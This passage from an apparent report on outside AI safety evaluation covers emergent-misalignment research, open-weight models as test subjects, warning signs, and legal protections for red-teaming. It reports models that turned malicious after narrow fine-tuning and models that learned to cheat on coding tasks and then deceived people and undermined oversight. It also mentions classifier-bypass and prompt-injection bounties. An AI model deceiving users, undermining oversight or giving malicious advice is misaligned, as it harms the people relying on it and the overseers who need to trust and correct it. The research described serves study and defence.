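Outsiders can also discover behaviour that nobody was testing for. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. This is a propensity rather than a capability, but finding it required training the model. Outsiders can train GPT-4o only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, because its weights aren't public. Tlaie and Farrell class comparisons of a model's safety before and after fine-tuning as tests that need more than black-box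 access.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the finding in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and showed that training on bad advice in many fields, including health, law and car maintenance, had the same effect. A version of GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice.

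OpenAI's researchers could use versions of the models that outsiders can't get. They repeated the experiment on a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which had no safety training, and saw a similar effect, so safety training was probably not the cause. They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers.

To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into features that people can try to interpret. They looked for features that became more active after the bad training, then strengthened or weakened each one to see whether the model's behaviour changed. They narrowed 2.1 million features down to ten that strongly affected misalignment. Strengthening one, which they called the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained models behave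 better.

The researchers also found that training on only 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment that the insecure code had caused. They proposed monitoring features such as the toxic persona during training, because these sometimes showed signs of misalignment before the model's answers did. More realistic training data had weaker effects. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks deceived people and undermined oversight more often, but they didn't become broadly malicious.

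### Open-weight models as substitutes

Academics, who lacked OpenAI's access to GPT-4o's activations, could study the same effect in models they had downloaded. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used similar methods on four open-weight models. Strengthening single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents from a public training collection for text that activated these features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. That search is hard to do for a closed model because its training data are usually secret.

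Much of the outside research on hidden abilities, including the work on password locks, unlearning and reference-grafting, has used open-weight models. A downloaded copy of such a model stays the same, whereas a company can update or withdraw a closed model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, reports that the company's open-weight model Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Anyone with enough computing power can test those figures on the same weights, even years from now.

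A dangerous skill in an open-weight model is a good reason to look for the same skill in closed models. AISI measured open-weight models as four to seven months behind closed ones on cybersecurity tasks, so if training brings out a hacking skill in an open-weight model today, developers of closed models may well have had models with the same potential months ago.

The best closed models may already have a skill that an open-weight model lacks, because models can improve a lot in several months at the current pace. AISI's comparison also covers only cybersecurity. The gap in biology could be larger or smaller, for instance if a developer removes biological material from its training data.

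Two models with the same score can also differ in ways that matter for safety. Testing an open-weight model can't reveal what Fable 5's classifiers miss, and it may be a poor guide to whether GPT-6 Astra would hide its reasoning. Findings about how to test a model probably transfer to closed models better than findings about what a particular model will do. If a few training examples recover hidden skills in several open-weight families, evaluators have a good case for asking to try the same on a closed model.

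Free weights can still be expensive to use. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they take up about 500 gigabytes, which is more than the combined memory of six 80-gigabyte AI chips. Full training needs several times as much memory. Many academics therefore study much smaller models, which are even further behind the leading closed ones.

### Warning signs that outsiders can see

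Outsiders can watch for several signs that AI is becoming more dangerous. The delays in the table are rough estimates. Only the figure for cheaper replication comes from a systematic comparison.

| Warning sign | What outsiders can see | Likely delay | Inside evidence that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jump in public benchmarks | Scores of released models | Days after release, but often months after training ended | Scores of unreleased models and records of how they were trained |
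| Expert-level scores in a dangerous field | Results on tests such as the VCT, if filters let the questions through | Weeks after release, or longer if filters block the test | Results from a helpful-only version with the filters off |
| Measured uplift | Trials that compare people with and without AI | Six months to more than a year | The company's own trials, with full transcripts |
| Real-world misuse | Reports from victims, security firms, police or the developer | Weeks to years, and some cases may never become public | Account records and flagged conversations |
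| Cheaper replication | A cheaper or open-weight model that matches an earlier result | About four to seven months on cyber tasks | Training costs, and whether the skill needed special data or methods |

Benchmark scores are usually available first, but they also cause the most false alarms, because leaked questions or a new scaffold can raise them even when the model itself hasn't improved. Expert-level scores are more specific, though the novice trial shows that they may be a poor guide to what an untrained person can do. Outsiders would still be wrong to dismiss them, because a trained biologist could make better use of the same answers.

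Measuring uplift gets much closer to the actual danger, but the results arrive late. Hong and colleagues began their trial in June 2025 and published in February 2026. Within two months of publication, SecureBio was testing a model that outscored every virologist on the VCT. The trial's finding remains valid for the models it used, but for current models it mainly shows how large the gap between a test score and a practical result can be.

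Real-world misuse would be the clearest sign of danger, but a lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety. Attackers try not to be noticed, and investigators may never learn that an AI model helped. The developer can search its records for the account behind an attack, but not if the attacker used a downloaded model, which is why cheaper replication is worrying.

Outsiders learn about most of companies' internal evidence only when the companies choose to publish it. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* gives two examples from 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results, so during that time nobody outside the company could tell whether it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that companies should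 disclose such capabilities closer to when they notice them. That would give governments and biosecurity experts more time to prepare, whenever the model is released.

### What gets in the way

Rate limits and refusals make outside testing difficult, and a company's rules can make it risky. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of the research needed to find serious flaws. A company could close a researcher's account or sue them, even if the research was in the public interest.

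The researchers knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during such work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist's account, without warning or explanation, while the artist was investigating whether the company's image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. A suspension can end a study and also disrupt all of a researcher's other work, which often depends on the same account.

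Two US laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows companies to sue over unauthorised access to a computer. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits over bypassing technical protections for copyrighted works. It isn't clear how either applies to someone who persuades a model to break its rules, and a researcher may not want to be the person whose lawsuit settles the question. The Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't prevent a company from suing, and much research on AI safety isn't security research in the usual sense.

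These risks influence what people study. According to Longpre and colleagues, researchers may choose milder attacks, or wait to see what happens to others who go first. Much of the work they knew of was on Meta's Llama models, which nobody can lock a researcher out of, and on OpenAI's, where enforcement was often lax. If this is right, the public knows least about the most sensitive questions. The account comes from informal conversations among people who did such research, so it probably understates the problem by leaving out those who gave up.

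Some people also lack the money or expert help to run these studies. In the novice trial, researchers paid participants by the hour for more than 22,000 hours. A shadow evaluation needs experts who have an unpublished paper and are willing to spend days on a review, so Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers.

Model changes also disrupt long studies the most. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during the last weeks of the novice trial, and the AI group could use them immediately. This access was realistic, but it means the trial measured a changing mixture of models.

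Researchers who find something dangerous must decide how much to publish. A detailed account lets others check the result but may help an attacker. Hong and colleagues had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts approve publication. SecureBio quoted one of GPT-5.5's partial refusals but replaced the sensitive terms with general descriptions, so readers can see the problem without learning the answer. Without clear rules, some researchers share their findings only with close contacts. This keeps the details from attackers, but also from people who could check the work or fix the flaw.

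### Legal protection and flaw reporting

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two commitments. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension, or at least give them a fair way to get an account back.

In return, researchers would test only the systems the rules cover and would not harm users or look at other people's data. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Whether a researcher acted in good faith would depend on their conduct, and the company would not be the only one to decide.

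A company could protect researchers' accounts from suspension by letting universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would be responsible for any misuse by the people it approved. Meta already has a similar arrangement with the University of Michigan for sharing social media data with researchers. A company unwilling to let others approve researchers could instead set up a transparent appeals process for those it suspends.

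Someone could pretend to be a researcher to get harmful help. Longpre and colleagues reply that only people who follow the rules would have protection, so malicious users would still face the usual penalties. Relying on penalties afterwards works well for most flaws, such as biased or abusive output. It works less well for biological weapons, because closing an account doesn't take back the information. Approving researchers in advance seems better there, even though it is slower and excludes some people.

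Neither commitment would give outsiders a less restricted model. Safe harbours make it easier to find flaws in a product's safeguards, but testers who want to measure what the underlying model can do would still need verified access.

After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", but left some doubt about what these terms covered. In March 2024, Anthropic's and Meta's safe harbours still covered only traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Both companies also kept the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which greatly weakens the protection for anyone whose findings embarrass them. Of the seven companies in the comparison, only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process for enforcement decisions.

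Companies have also paid outsiders to find particular flaws. Anthropic's bug bounty for Fable 5 covered ways to get past its classifiers, and Reflection AI describes a public bounty for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions are placed in text that a model reads. Bounties give researchers permission and some income, but the company chooses the target, and bounties like these don't cover research on whether a model helps novices in a laboratory.

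Reporting procedures also differ between companies, so a researcher who finds the same weakness in five models may have to follow five sets of rules. A shared system would let one report reach every affected developer, with a common format and publication date. It would be most useful for flaws that come from the way most language models work, since the first developer to hear of one has little reason to warn its competitors. A 90-day delay before publication gives the developer of a closed model time to fix a flaw for every user. The developer of an open-weight model can release a corrected version in that time, but people who have already downloaded the old one can keep using it.
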